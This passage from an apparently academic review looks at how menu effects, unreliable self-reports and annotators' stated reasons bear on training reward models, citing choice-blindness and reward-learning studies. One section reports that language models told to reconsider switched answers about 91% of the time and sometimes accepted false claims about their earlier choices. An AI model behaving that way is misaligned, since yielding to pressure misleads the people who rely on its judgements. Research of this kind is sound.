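Suppose attention is 0.4 for price and 0.5 for quality. The target is cheaper and the competitor has higher quality, so people choose the target 21.7% of the time and the competitor 23.3%. Now add a decoy that is worse than the target on both attributes but cheaper than the competitor. The target gains a point on both attributes, while the competitor gains one only on quality. The target's share falls to 18.3% and the competitor's to 15.8%, which reverses their order.

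Basu Mallik and colleagues count this reversal as an attraction effect, but it is weaker than the one in Huber's experiment. The target's own share fell, so the example doesn't violate regularity. The decoy also gets 10.8%, nearly a quarter of all purchases, whereas hardly anyone chose Huber's decoys.

The rule can't produce a compromise effect in which people choose the middle option most often. Suppose one option is best on price and worst on quality, a second is the reverse, and a third is in the middle on both. Leaving out the common factor, their totals are:

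- cheap option: $3\gamma(\text{price}) + \gamma(\text{quality})$
- middle option: $2\gamma(\text{price}) + 2\gamma(\text{quality})$
- high-quality option: $\gamma(\text{price}) + 3\gamma(\text{quality})$.

The middle option's total is exactly the average of the other two totals, so it can't be larger than both. Changing the attention given to price or quality only favors one extreme over the other.

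Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest making the credit for rank non-linear. For example, if third, second and first place earned 1, 2.5 and 3 points, and both attributes got equal attention, the middle option would win by 5 points to 4. This describes someone who cares more about avoiding the worst than about getting the best. A researcher who asked only which attributes the person noticed would have missed this change in how the person combines them.

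### Fitting the menu without naming a reason

A large enough model can fit menu effects without any of these mechanisms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, describe a neural network that takes a whole menu as input and gives each option a score that depends on the others. They break the score of option $j$ into parts:

$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \dots$$

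The first part is the option's score on its own. Next come the separate effects of each other option, then the extra effect of each pair, and so on. A decoy $k$ that helps the target has a positive $v_j(\{k\})$. Suppose two beers start with equal scores and almost nobody chooses the decoy. If the decoy adds 0.37 to the target's score, the target's share rises from 50% to 59%, about the average gain in Huber's experiment. A compromise effect is a positive $v_j(\{k,l\})$, because the option is in the middle only when both extremes are present.

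With ten products, each could have 512 such terms, far too many to estimate separately. DeepHalo learns from the products' features, so it can apply what it learns about one decoy to another. Each layer of the network adds one order of interaction, so a developer can model decoys, for example, without modeling every possible combination. DeepHalo predicted choices at least as well as leading alternatives on synthetic and real data.

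This kind of model needs some limit, because with a separate score for every option on every menu it could fit any set of choices, just as labelling each option with its menu does. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by sharing what the network learns across similar products, but a positive decoy term still doesn't show why the decoy helped. People may have wanted a choice they could defend, or the decoy may have made a difference in quality look smaller.

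A developer who only wants to predict choices from similar menus doesn't need to know which view explains attraction and compromise effects. A score that depends on the menu is enough, and the existence of these effects alone isn't evidence that people's reasons have changed. Much chatbot training avoids both effects because annotators see only two answers at a time, but the effects could still appear when annotators rank three or more.

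Other findings do support modelling reasons, or at least how people see the options. The two descriptions of the disease programmes have the same outcomes, so a network that receives only the outcomes will miss the difference. It will also miss the effect of Simonson's audience, and of showing a television's picture quality as a photo instead of a rating. A network could learn these effects if its input included the wording, the audience or the format, but someone must first think to record them. A theory of reasons helps people decide what to record. It suggests, for instance, that annotators who must defend their rankings to a supervisor may favour safe, middling answers more than they would in private, and that a reward model trained on their rankings could learn to do the same.

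## Whether people can report their reasons

An annotator's explanation of a ranking helps a reward model only if it is related to what actually motivated the ranking. Lying is a fairly small part of the problem. Psychologists have found many situations in which people sincerely and fluently give the wrong reasons for their choices.

### Four pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before they decide. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

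In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". This pair made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share giving the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. These explanations may have been true but incomplete. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it didn't need the cue, but no student could tell whether they were in that half.

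People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect. Another 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without the description guessed that it would have increased the impact on them too.

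Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain a choice by applying a general theory about what usually affects people, without consulting any memory of how they made the choice. A stranger with the same theory would give the same explanation. A reward model trained on such reasons would learn what annotators believe makes an answer good, but nothing about how they made the particular choice.

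The theory is sometimes right, though. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real influence is easy to notice and a plausible cause of the choice. An annotator who picks an answer because it corrects a factual error will probably say so. The annotator probably won't know if the answer's place on the screen made the difference, but a developer can deal with that by randomising the order.

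They also acknowledged limits in their studies. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. Participants answered all the questions seconds or minutes after the choice, so the experiments didn't test what people could report while still deciding.

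### Reasons for the wrong face

The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced, so it can't prove any one person's explanation wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's famous article. By then they had found a way to show that an individual's stated reason couldn't be right.

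*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) introduced a method that relies on a card trick. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who later claimed to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. People noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they were no better at spotting swaps between faces that looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

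People's explanations for swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might praise the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others described the face they had originally chosen. So some people invented a reason while others remembered part of a real one, and their confidence did not indicate which.

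Moral opinions are only somewhat harder to swap. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some people judged general principles and others judged current issues, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. When the experimenter asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion, and many argued for it coherently.

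People with stronger views on a statement noticed the reversals more often. But even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale, people missed almost a third of them. People who thought they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than others.

These experiments show that people can give a convincing reason they never had, but not that they usually do so. Someone who finds a forged entry in their diary might explain it in good faith, and this wouldn't make their memories of other days false. Similarly, an experimenter whom the participants had no reason to distrust gave them misleading evidence about what they had chosen.

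### Swapped chatbot answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on people doing the work of AI annotators. Fifty people, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from the HH-RLHF dataset. After some of the choices, Wu showed them a new page with the answer they had supposedly chosen and asked them to justify it. On four of these pages, the answer was the one they had rejected.

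People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. One person chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and picked the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

| What people judged | People | Changes noticed at the time |
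|---|---|---|
| Faces | 120 | 13% |
| Moral principles | 81 | 34% |
| Current moral issues | 79 | 49% |
| Chatbot answers | 50 | 9% |

The figure for chatbot answers probably exaggerates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification explicitly mentioned it, and the page didn't show the two answers side by side. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the trick in a later questionnaire without having objected to any swap. They may have found it easier to write a suitable justification and move on. Wu replies that this makes no difference to the data, since an annotator who notices a problem and doesn't mention it leaves the same record as one who doesn't notice.

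That reply is correct about written reasons, but the participants chose before the swap, so it didn't affect their clicks. Real annotation platforms also don't swap answers. A sensible precaution would be to keep both answers on screen, with the chosen one marked, while people write their reasons.

Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't clearly help. Wu told 15 models, most of them old by late 2026, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. When the models could still see their earlier reasoning, nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply gave only a choice, which suggests that it had been relying on its written reasoning. Six models almost always rejected the false claim either way. But when Wu correctly described a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model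 switched about 91% of the time.

Rankings can be unreliable, as reasons can. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no preference to report. Someone who has no view about which of two routine greetings is better still has to choose one. Any reason they gave would be invented, and their choice wouldn't reflect a preference either. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, dropping the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

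They recommend checking whether people give the same answer on different days and under different wordings. These checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. One annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both pass the checks, and their rankings look like a disagreement about values. Asking each for a sentence of explanation might show that they were answering different questions.

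### Running out of reasons

Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues described a different kind of failure, which they called moral dumbfounding. They told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students thought this was wrong and mentioned dangers such as birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many students gave up their reasons one by one but kept their verdict. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

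Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that many people don't believe the story. These people think the siblings could well come to harm, whatever the experimenter tells them, so they have a good reason for their verdict. Once Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on breaking a moral norm, hardly any dumbfounded people were left.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in 2020 that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire is different from having based a judgment on it. They excluded participants only if those participants had also mentioned the reason themselves, and in later studies only if they applied it consistently to other cases. Dumbfounding reappeared under this stricter standard.

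Royzman's point seems right about many of the original students, so an interviewer who dismisses a reason because the scenario excludes it may be dismissing the real one. McHugh's standard is better for deciding which reasons a learner should trust, because it requires the reason to predict something. Annotators should probably be allowed to say that they can't explain a choice, since a gap in the data is less harmful than a made-up reason.

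### When explaining changes the preference

Asking for a reason can also change what someone prefers. In 1991 Jonathan Schooler and Nisbett's co-author Timothy Wilson had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it.

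Wilson and Schooler attribute this to some qualities being easier to put into words than others. A student asked to write down reasons may mention that a jam is lumpy, and then give lumpiness more weight than they did when tasting it. In Dietrich and List's terms, the request makes the describable properties salient. The stated reason may then accurately describe the new preference, but the request helped create that preference.

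Choice blindness can have similar lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which people who unknowingly accepted a face they had not chosen favoured it in later choices, and others in which reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote.

Developers can protect a ranking by collecting it before they ask for the reason, but this protects only the first ranking. An annotator who has just written that an answer was "well organised" may look for good organisation in the next 50 pairs.

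Whether the change is harmful depends on the subject. There is little reason to favor a preference for a jam that appears only when people have to write about it, but many people would rather act on the moral judgement they reach after thinking about their reasons.

### Knowing what you weighed but not why

Much of the evidence against self-knowledge concerns what caused a choice rather than what the person was considering when they made it. For example, Coco, the dinner guest who wants the biggest fruit when he smells chocolate, could correctly say that he took the banana because it was big, without realising that the chocolate had made him care about size. Dietrich and List separate these two things in their model, but they don't discuss what Coco himself knows. People are probably better at reporting which properties they weighed than what made them weigh those properties.

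The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection in a similar way. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection properly concerns only the process. On this view, a shopper who says that the last pair of stockings felt softest may be describing the decision correctly. The pair's position may have made it feel softest, but the shopper never claimed to know why it felt that way.

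A learner could use the shopper's report, because someone who prefers soft stockings will probably choose the softer pair when the pairs actually differ. The report wouldn't predict what happens when the shop rearranges the display, but an experimenter can find that out by rearranging it. People could therefore tell the learner which properties they weighed, while experiments that vary the setting show what made them weigh those properties.

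This defence doesn't cover the worst cases of choice blindness. Someone who explains their choice by praising the dark hair of a woman they rejected is wrong about what they weighed, not just about what caused them to weigh it.

### Twenty people and one kidney

Choosing which patient should get a kidney is a good test of whether stated reasons are useful, because people rarely have a habit to fall back on and the patients' features can be listed in advance. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public. They asked each person which patient features should matter, then had them choose between the patients in three pairs, explaining their thinking. They built the first pair around features the person had just called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from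 Boerstler's study, where people had often changed their answers when shown the same pair again.

Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weight can't express. Three counted dependents only as "some" or "none". One of them explained that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child or two might lose a parent. Four thought that time on the waiting list mattered only once it reached about five years. The interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so this rule seems to have come from the interview.

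When a decision was difficult, eight people settled it by a single feature, though they didn't all use the same one. For the same pair of patients, one person chose the patient who would gain more years of life and another chose the one who had waited longer. Four people gave each patient points and added them up. Others let one feature change the importance of another, for example by counting dependent children only if they were young.

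People also had different reasons for caring about the same feature. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how much the patient had suffered, and some thought it was only fair to serve people in turn. These groups might give waiting time the same weight but would disagree about a patient who had waited for years in fairly good health. People concerned with fairness would still favour this patient, while those concerned with urgency wouldn't.

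Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining themselves. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant were irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said more information might change them. Deliberation may have improved these people's judgement, but it also means that a rule from the start of the interview wouldn't have predicted their choices at the end.

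At the end, the interviewers showed people five general strategies, including going with their gut, using if-then rules, and weighing the features. Many said weighing features described them best, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Their general descriptions mostly lacked the detail needed to reconstruct how they had decided, and the reasons they had given for particular choices were more informative. This suggests asking annotators why they preferred one answer to another, rather than what they look for in answers.

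Keswani and colleagues also found that many people confused how they had decided with how a hospital ought to decide. This is unsurprising, because the interviewers had asked them to imagine being on a committee that writes rules for allocating kidneys. A reason stated in this setting may be closer to what the person considers a normative reason than to what moved them.

### Fitting the rules to choices

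Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can represent rules like these and learn them from choices alone. It works in two stages. First it converts each feature of a patient into points, using a separate curve $h_i$ for each feature. Then it adds up the points and compares the patients:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\Big),$$

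where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values on feature $i$. The main restriction on each curve is that it must never change direction, so more dependents can't help a patient up to some number and count against them after that.

Different curves give different rules:

- If every curve is a straight line, $h_i(x) = w_i x$, the model is ordinary logistic regression with one weight per feature.
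- A threshold is a curve that jumps once and is otherwise flat, such as one point for having any dependents.
- Diminishing returns are a curve that flattens out. With a logarithm, going from 5 to 10 extra years of life adds as many points as going from 10 to 20.
- A simple form of tallying gives each patient one point for every threshold they pass.

In a more flexible version, one feature can change the curves for the others. For example, years of life might add points only for patients without dependents.

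Cousins and colleagues derive this form from axioms. The most important is that the probability of choosing A over C can be calculated from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. With the logistic function, if someone chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, those probabilities correspond to gaps of 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so they should choose A over C 95% of the time. Another axiom requires the effects of changing two features to combine in a regular way, which allows each feature to have its own curve.

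The researchers fitted a separate model to each person in data from Boerstler's two studies. The data covered 15 people with about 383 answers each and 40 people with about 330 each. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules based on the interviews. They trained each model on 70% of a person's choices, tested its predictions on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

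| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model clearly beat decision trees, but for real people it was no more accurate than logistic regression. It did beat logistic regression on the simulated deciders, which the researchers had programmed to use thresholds, diminishing returns and tallying, so the method can find such rules when they exist. It remains unclear how many real people use them, partly because linear models already predict about nine choices in ten and some of the remaining errors must come from people's inconsistency.

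The fitted curves can still be informative. For one participant in the first study, going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and extra years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. The two-stage model predicted this person's choices with 0.78 accuracy. Logistic regression, which did not capture the threshold or the interaction, reached 0.76, and a decision tree reached 0.70.

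### Checking what people say against what they choose

These curves resemble what people said in the interviews, but the curves and the interviews come from different groups of people. Cousins and colleagues didn't compare anyone's fitted rules with that person's own account, and they say their models still need testing with users. The interviewees made only three choices each, far too few to fit a model.

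Some of the rules people described don't fit the model at all. Seven of the 20 interviewees ignored or played down small differences. Suppose someone ignores any difference of two years or less on the waiting list. They treat waits of zero and two years as equal, and waits of two and four years as equal, but prefer a patient who has waited four years to one who has just joined. If the first two pairs have equal scores, the third must as well, so no curve can reproduce this rule.

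Tallying can also produce circular preferences, like those between the ornament boxes. One of the five simulated deciders counted how many features favoured each patient. It was the only one for which the two-stage model wasn't the most accurate, possibly because of these cycles.

If the model can represent a rule that someone states, a well-chosen comparison can test it. Suppose someone says they care whether a patient has dependents but not how many, while logistic regression estimates that they give each dependent a weight of 1. Both accounts add 0.1 points for each year of life gained.

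| Patient | Dependents | Years gained | Score with a weight per dependent | Score under the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two accounts make the same prediction for every pair in which neither patient has more than one dependent. For this pair, the first gives a 62% probability that the person will choose A, and the second gives a 62% probability that they will choose B. One answer would therefore be weak evidence, but a few dozen answers to pairs like this would usually show which account was better.

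Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that a researcher could also ask a stranger to guess the person's rule from a description of the task, then compare how well the guess and the person's own account predict the person's choices. If the guess predicts them just as well, the person may only be repeating a common theory about how people decide. If the person's own account predicts them better, the person knows something about their reasons that a stranger doesn't.

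## Whether stated reasons make reward models generalise better

A reward model can predict choices almost perfectly and still result in a robot that does the wrong thing. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between clips for each of three simulated tasks. In each comparison, a program picked the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

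| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of robot trained on true reward | Success of robot trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 97% | 1% |

The failing robots scored higher than the competent ones under the learned rewards, so the problem was the rewards, not how the robots learned from them.

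In most of the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if it is behind. A good score would fall as the spoon got further away in either direction, like $-|d|$, but the model learned something closer to $-d$. Both scores rise by 15 as the spoon moves from 20 cm to 5 cm in front of the mouth. If the spoon then goes 10 cm past the mouth, $-|d|$ is −10 but $-d$ is +10, so the learned score rewards the robot for reaching behind the person's head.

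The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movement had been slightly more common in the better clips. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake "reward confusion" and compares it to a well-known problem in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

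Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds from the model's input helped the reaching robot a great deal. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose reward model used the right feature in the wrong way. A reason like "the spoon is closer to the mouth" would help there only if the model treated "closer" as a distance and not a direction. For the scratching robot, the biggest improvement came from adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. The model could have computed this from its existing inputs, but hadn't learned to.

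### Three ways a reason could help

Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features matter. If this improves a reward model, there are at least three possible explanations:

- Reasons may simply provide more information. A comparison gives at most one bit, while naming one feature out of seven can add up to 2.8 bits. In that case, enough extra comparisons of the same kind should work just as well.
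- Reasons may identify the feature that caused the choice. Extra comparisons of the same kind would then be a poor substitute, and the benefit should be greatest when features that used to occur together come apart.
- Reasons may act as regularisation, which means anything that discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its data. A penalty on extreme scores might then do the same job without any reasons.

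High accuracy on familiar comparisons doesn't show which explanation is right. In one of Tien's experiments, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on such comparisons led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%.

### Choosing a reason from a list

The easiest thing to ask of people is to pick a reason that someone else has written down. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two clips of a simulated car and asked which they preferred and which feature was most responsible. They modelled the answer to the second question as

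$$P(\text{person names } f) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \theta_f\, |\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\, \theta_i\, |\Delta_i|}},$$

where $\theta_f$ is the weight on feature $f$, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the clips on that feature, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people answer.

In the earlier example of the large red box and the small blue one, take $\beta = 1$. Someone with weights of 2 on size and 0 on redness would name size with probability 0.88. The probability is 0.50 if the weights are equal and 0.12 if they are reversed. The same three people would choose a large blue box over a small red one with the same probabilities. So if people name features as reliably as they choose boxes, the answer "size" is as informative as the comparison missing from the data, and collecting it doesn't require a large blue box.

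Ten students answered 20 comparison questions with the feature question and 20 without it. They then compared the two resulting cars in ten new situations, and 74% of the time they chose the one that had learned from features. In a pilot study, people also made more reliable comparisons when they had to name a feature. For two clips whose scores differ by half a point, the estimates imply that people would pick the better one 94% of the time if they had to name a feature and 69% of the time if they didn't. However, when the program was going to ask about features, it favoured pairs of clips that differed in only a few ways, so some of the benefit may have come from easier comparisons.

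Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let people tick several reasons at once, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They collected 350 comparisons of routes taken by a simulated off-road robot. Their network has one output for the reward and another that predicts which reasons people ticked. Both outputs use the same hidden layer, so learning to predict reasons also changes the features available to the reward. The total loss is

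$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}.$$

The last term, the smoothness term, penalises rewards that are large or change abruptly by adding the average squared reward to the average squared change between steps. Ignoring discounting, a four-step clip with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same total as one with rewards of 10, −8, 9 and −7, so comparisons of whole clips can't distinguish them. But a robot that follows the second set of rewards may behave erratically. The smoothness term is 1 for the first set and about 363 for the second.

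The researchers trained robots on the task's own reward plus the learned reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. Three people then compared the routes without knowing which robot had produced each one.

| Reward model learned from | Success (weight 0.1) | Raters' approval (weight 0.1) | Success (weight 0.2) | Raters' approval (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% | 33% | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
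| Choices and smoothness penalty | 75% | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| All three | 78% | 67% | 73% | 80% |

The last two rows weaken what would otherwise look like strong evidence for collecting reasons. The smoothness penalty raised approval at least as much as reasons did and required nothing from annotators. Adding reasons to a model that already had the penalty didn't raise approval at either weight, although the robot kept slightly further from obstacles. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty alone is a strong alternative. The differences between the last two rows are small for a study with three raters, and the test scenes didn't separate features that had occurred together in training. Reasons could still be useful when such features appear separately.

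### Explaining a choice in a sentence

A list of reasons can leave out the reason that mattered. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people explain their choices in their own words or leave the box blank. Participants watched a simulated robot move among three people towards a goal and imagined being one of them. GPT-4 converted each explanation into a feature, a judgement of whether the robot had done well on it, and a label for whether the feature's value was high or low. If someone praised the robot for keeping its distance, the program found the part of the clip where the robot was furthest from people and raised the reward for that part.

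Two groups of 20 people each provided 400 answers. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained without them. People gave an explanation for 61% of their preferences, so the method doesn't need one every time. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader about the features in 86% of cases, but in about 12% it reported a feature that the person hadn't mentioned.

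Holk and colleagues also ran simulations in which 200 comparisons with explanations worked better than 400 without. In one, a program rather than a person explained why one clip of a running cheetah was better, always in terms of forward speed. The cheetah's true reward is mostly for forward speed, so these explanations revealed most of what the model had to learn. Even so, training on the explanations without the rankings gave a much lower final reward, 635 instead of 2,378.

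Unlike a ranking of whole clips, an explanation in this system also identifies which part of a clip was good. This is useful, but it isn't the same as finding out which of two confounded features mattered.

Hwang and colleagues designed their method, ReCouPLe, for confounded features. A language model converts a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow $\psi$. A second network converts a clip of the robot into an arrow $\phi$ in the same space. ReCouPLe then splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

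$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

The clip's score is $\phi \cdot \theta$, where $\theta$ represents the description of the task. The score therefore splits into $r_\parallel$, which the reason explains, and $r_\perp$, which it doesn't. Training combines three losses:

- The reason loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, but calculated from $r_\parallel$ alone. The stated reason must account for the choice.
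- The equality loss is the squared difference between the two clips' values of $r_\perp$. Nothing else may account for the choice.
- The ratio loss applies when $r_\parallel$ makes up more than a set share of the score. It stops the network from putting everything it knows about the task into the reason. The rest of the score can still reflect things that both clips have, such as a firm grip.

In the toy-box example, suppose that the person explains that the box is larger, and that $\psi$ lines up with size. If we weight the first two losses equally and ignore the third, they distinguish between the three models, which the choices alone couldn't do.

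| Weights (size, redness) | Ordinary loss | Reason loss | Equality loss | Reason and equality losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.31 |
| (0, 2) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 4 | 4.69 |

But the network has to learn that $\psi$ lines up with size. The language model has never seen the cubes, so if the larger cube were always red, the network could represent redness along the arrow labelled "larger" and still satisfy every loss. The experiment avoids this by using several tasks that share the same reason. The larger cube is red when the robot has to pick it up and blue when the robot has to place it in a bin, so only size can explain both sets of choices in the same way.

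After training the models on 1,000 comparisons per task, the researchers swapped the colours and measured how often each model gave the higher score to the correct clip.

| Two-task model | Picking up | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Choices, with reasons as an extra training target | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| ReCouPLe | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ReCouPLe, with reasons for a quarter of the pairs | 0.78 | 0.94 |

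The model in the second row had the same reasons as ReCouPLe and learned to score clips along the reason's arrow, but other features could still influence its overall score. It did no better than a model without reasons. Removing the equality loss from ReCouPLe also lowered its average accuracy across the two tasks from 0.87 to 0.73. So the benefit came mainly from ruling out other explanations for the choice, not just from having more data about it.

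On the picking task, extra comparisons didn't make up for missing reasons either. ReCouPLe reached 0.73 with 200 comparisons per task, while the model without reasons reached 0.69 with 2,000. On the placing task, the corresponding scores were about equal. The result with a quarter of the reasons is less impressive than it looks, because every pair had the same reason, so the missing ones would have been easy to guess.

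More varied tasks can provide some of the same benefit as reasons. With four tasks, and each cube's size and colour given as numbers, average accuracy after the colour swap was 0.88 for ReCouPLe and 0.86 without reasons. With images instead, the averages were 0.99 and 0.71, so reasons helped much more when the relevant feature was harder to extract.

Hwang and colleagues also offer a looser version, which lets other features influence the choice as long as the reason has more influence. It brought almost no improvement in the two-task test above, but it makes more sense when people have several reasons at once. In another set of simulations, the reasons included "lifts puck cleanly" and "guides puck past wall". On a task for which the models had seen no comparisons, accuracy rose from 0.55 without reasons to 0.63 with the looser version and 0.66 with the strict one. Accuracy on one of the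 familiar tasks fell by 5 to 7 points.

A program generated every reason in these experiments. For the cubes, it always gave the true reason, and for the puck, it chose one of the true components of the reward, usually an important one. Real annotators would be less reliable, since people sometimes give confident reasons for choices they never made. When a stated reason is wrong, an equality loss could do harm by training the model to ignore the real one.

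### Judging one feature at a time

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people comparing two mushrooms to say which is better overall, then which is better on each feature, such as colour or smell, and finally to describe which features were important. (They are not the team that built digital twins of shoppers.) The loss averages two Bradley-Terry losses, one for whole mushrooms and one for their individual features. This requires the reward to be a sum of separate feature scores.

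The program also uses the description to create new comparisons. If someone doesn't mention a feature, the program treats it as irrelevant and swaps it between the two options. For the toy boxes, if the person says "because it's larger", the program can swap the colours and record that the person prefers a large blue box to a small red one. With six features and only one mentioned, a single answer produces 31 extra comparisons.

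This goes wrong if people mention only their main reason. Suppose a flight is better than its rival on price, airline and arrival time, with advantages worth 3, 2 and 2 points. The traveller chooses it and mentions only the price. If the program swaps the two flights' airlines and arrival times, the chosen flight is still 3 points ahead on price but 4 points behind on everything else. The program would record that the traveller still prefers it, although they would now choose the other flight.

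Peng and colleagues found in simulations that judging features and swapping unmentioned ones each helped, and that combining the two led to the fastest learning. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. The combination also beat ordinary comparisons when GPT-4 extracted the important features from flight descriptions written by real people. Each method received the same number of pairs, but someone who also judges six features gives seven answers per pair instead of one. The results therefore don't show whether the gains came from better identifying the important features or from having more information.

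In a study with 36 people, the combination again gave the most accurate rewards. However, the researchers had taught everyone a rule for scoring the mushrooms, so the study tested whether people could pass on reasons they had just learned, which is easier than working out why they prefer something. People who judged every feature took longer and found the task harder than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase in time or difficulty, which is odd because they had the most to do. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

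*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer from an instruction and a demonstration which parts of a scene are irrelevant, then trains the reward model so that its output doesn't change when those parts do. People don't have to list the features themselves, but the language model's inferences may not match what a particular person cares about.

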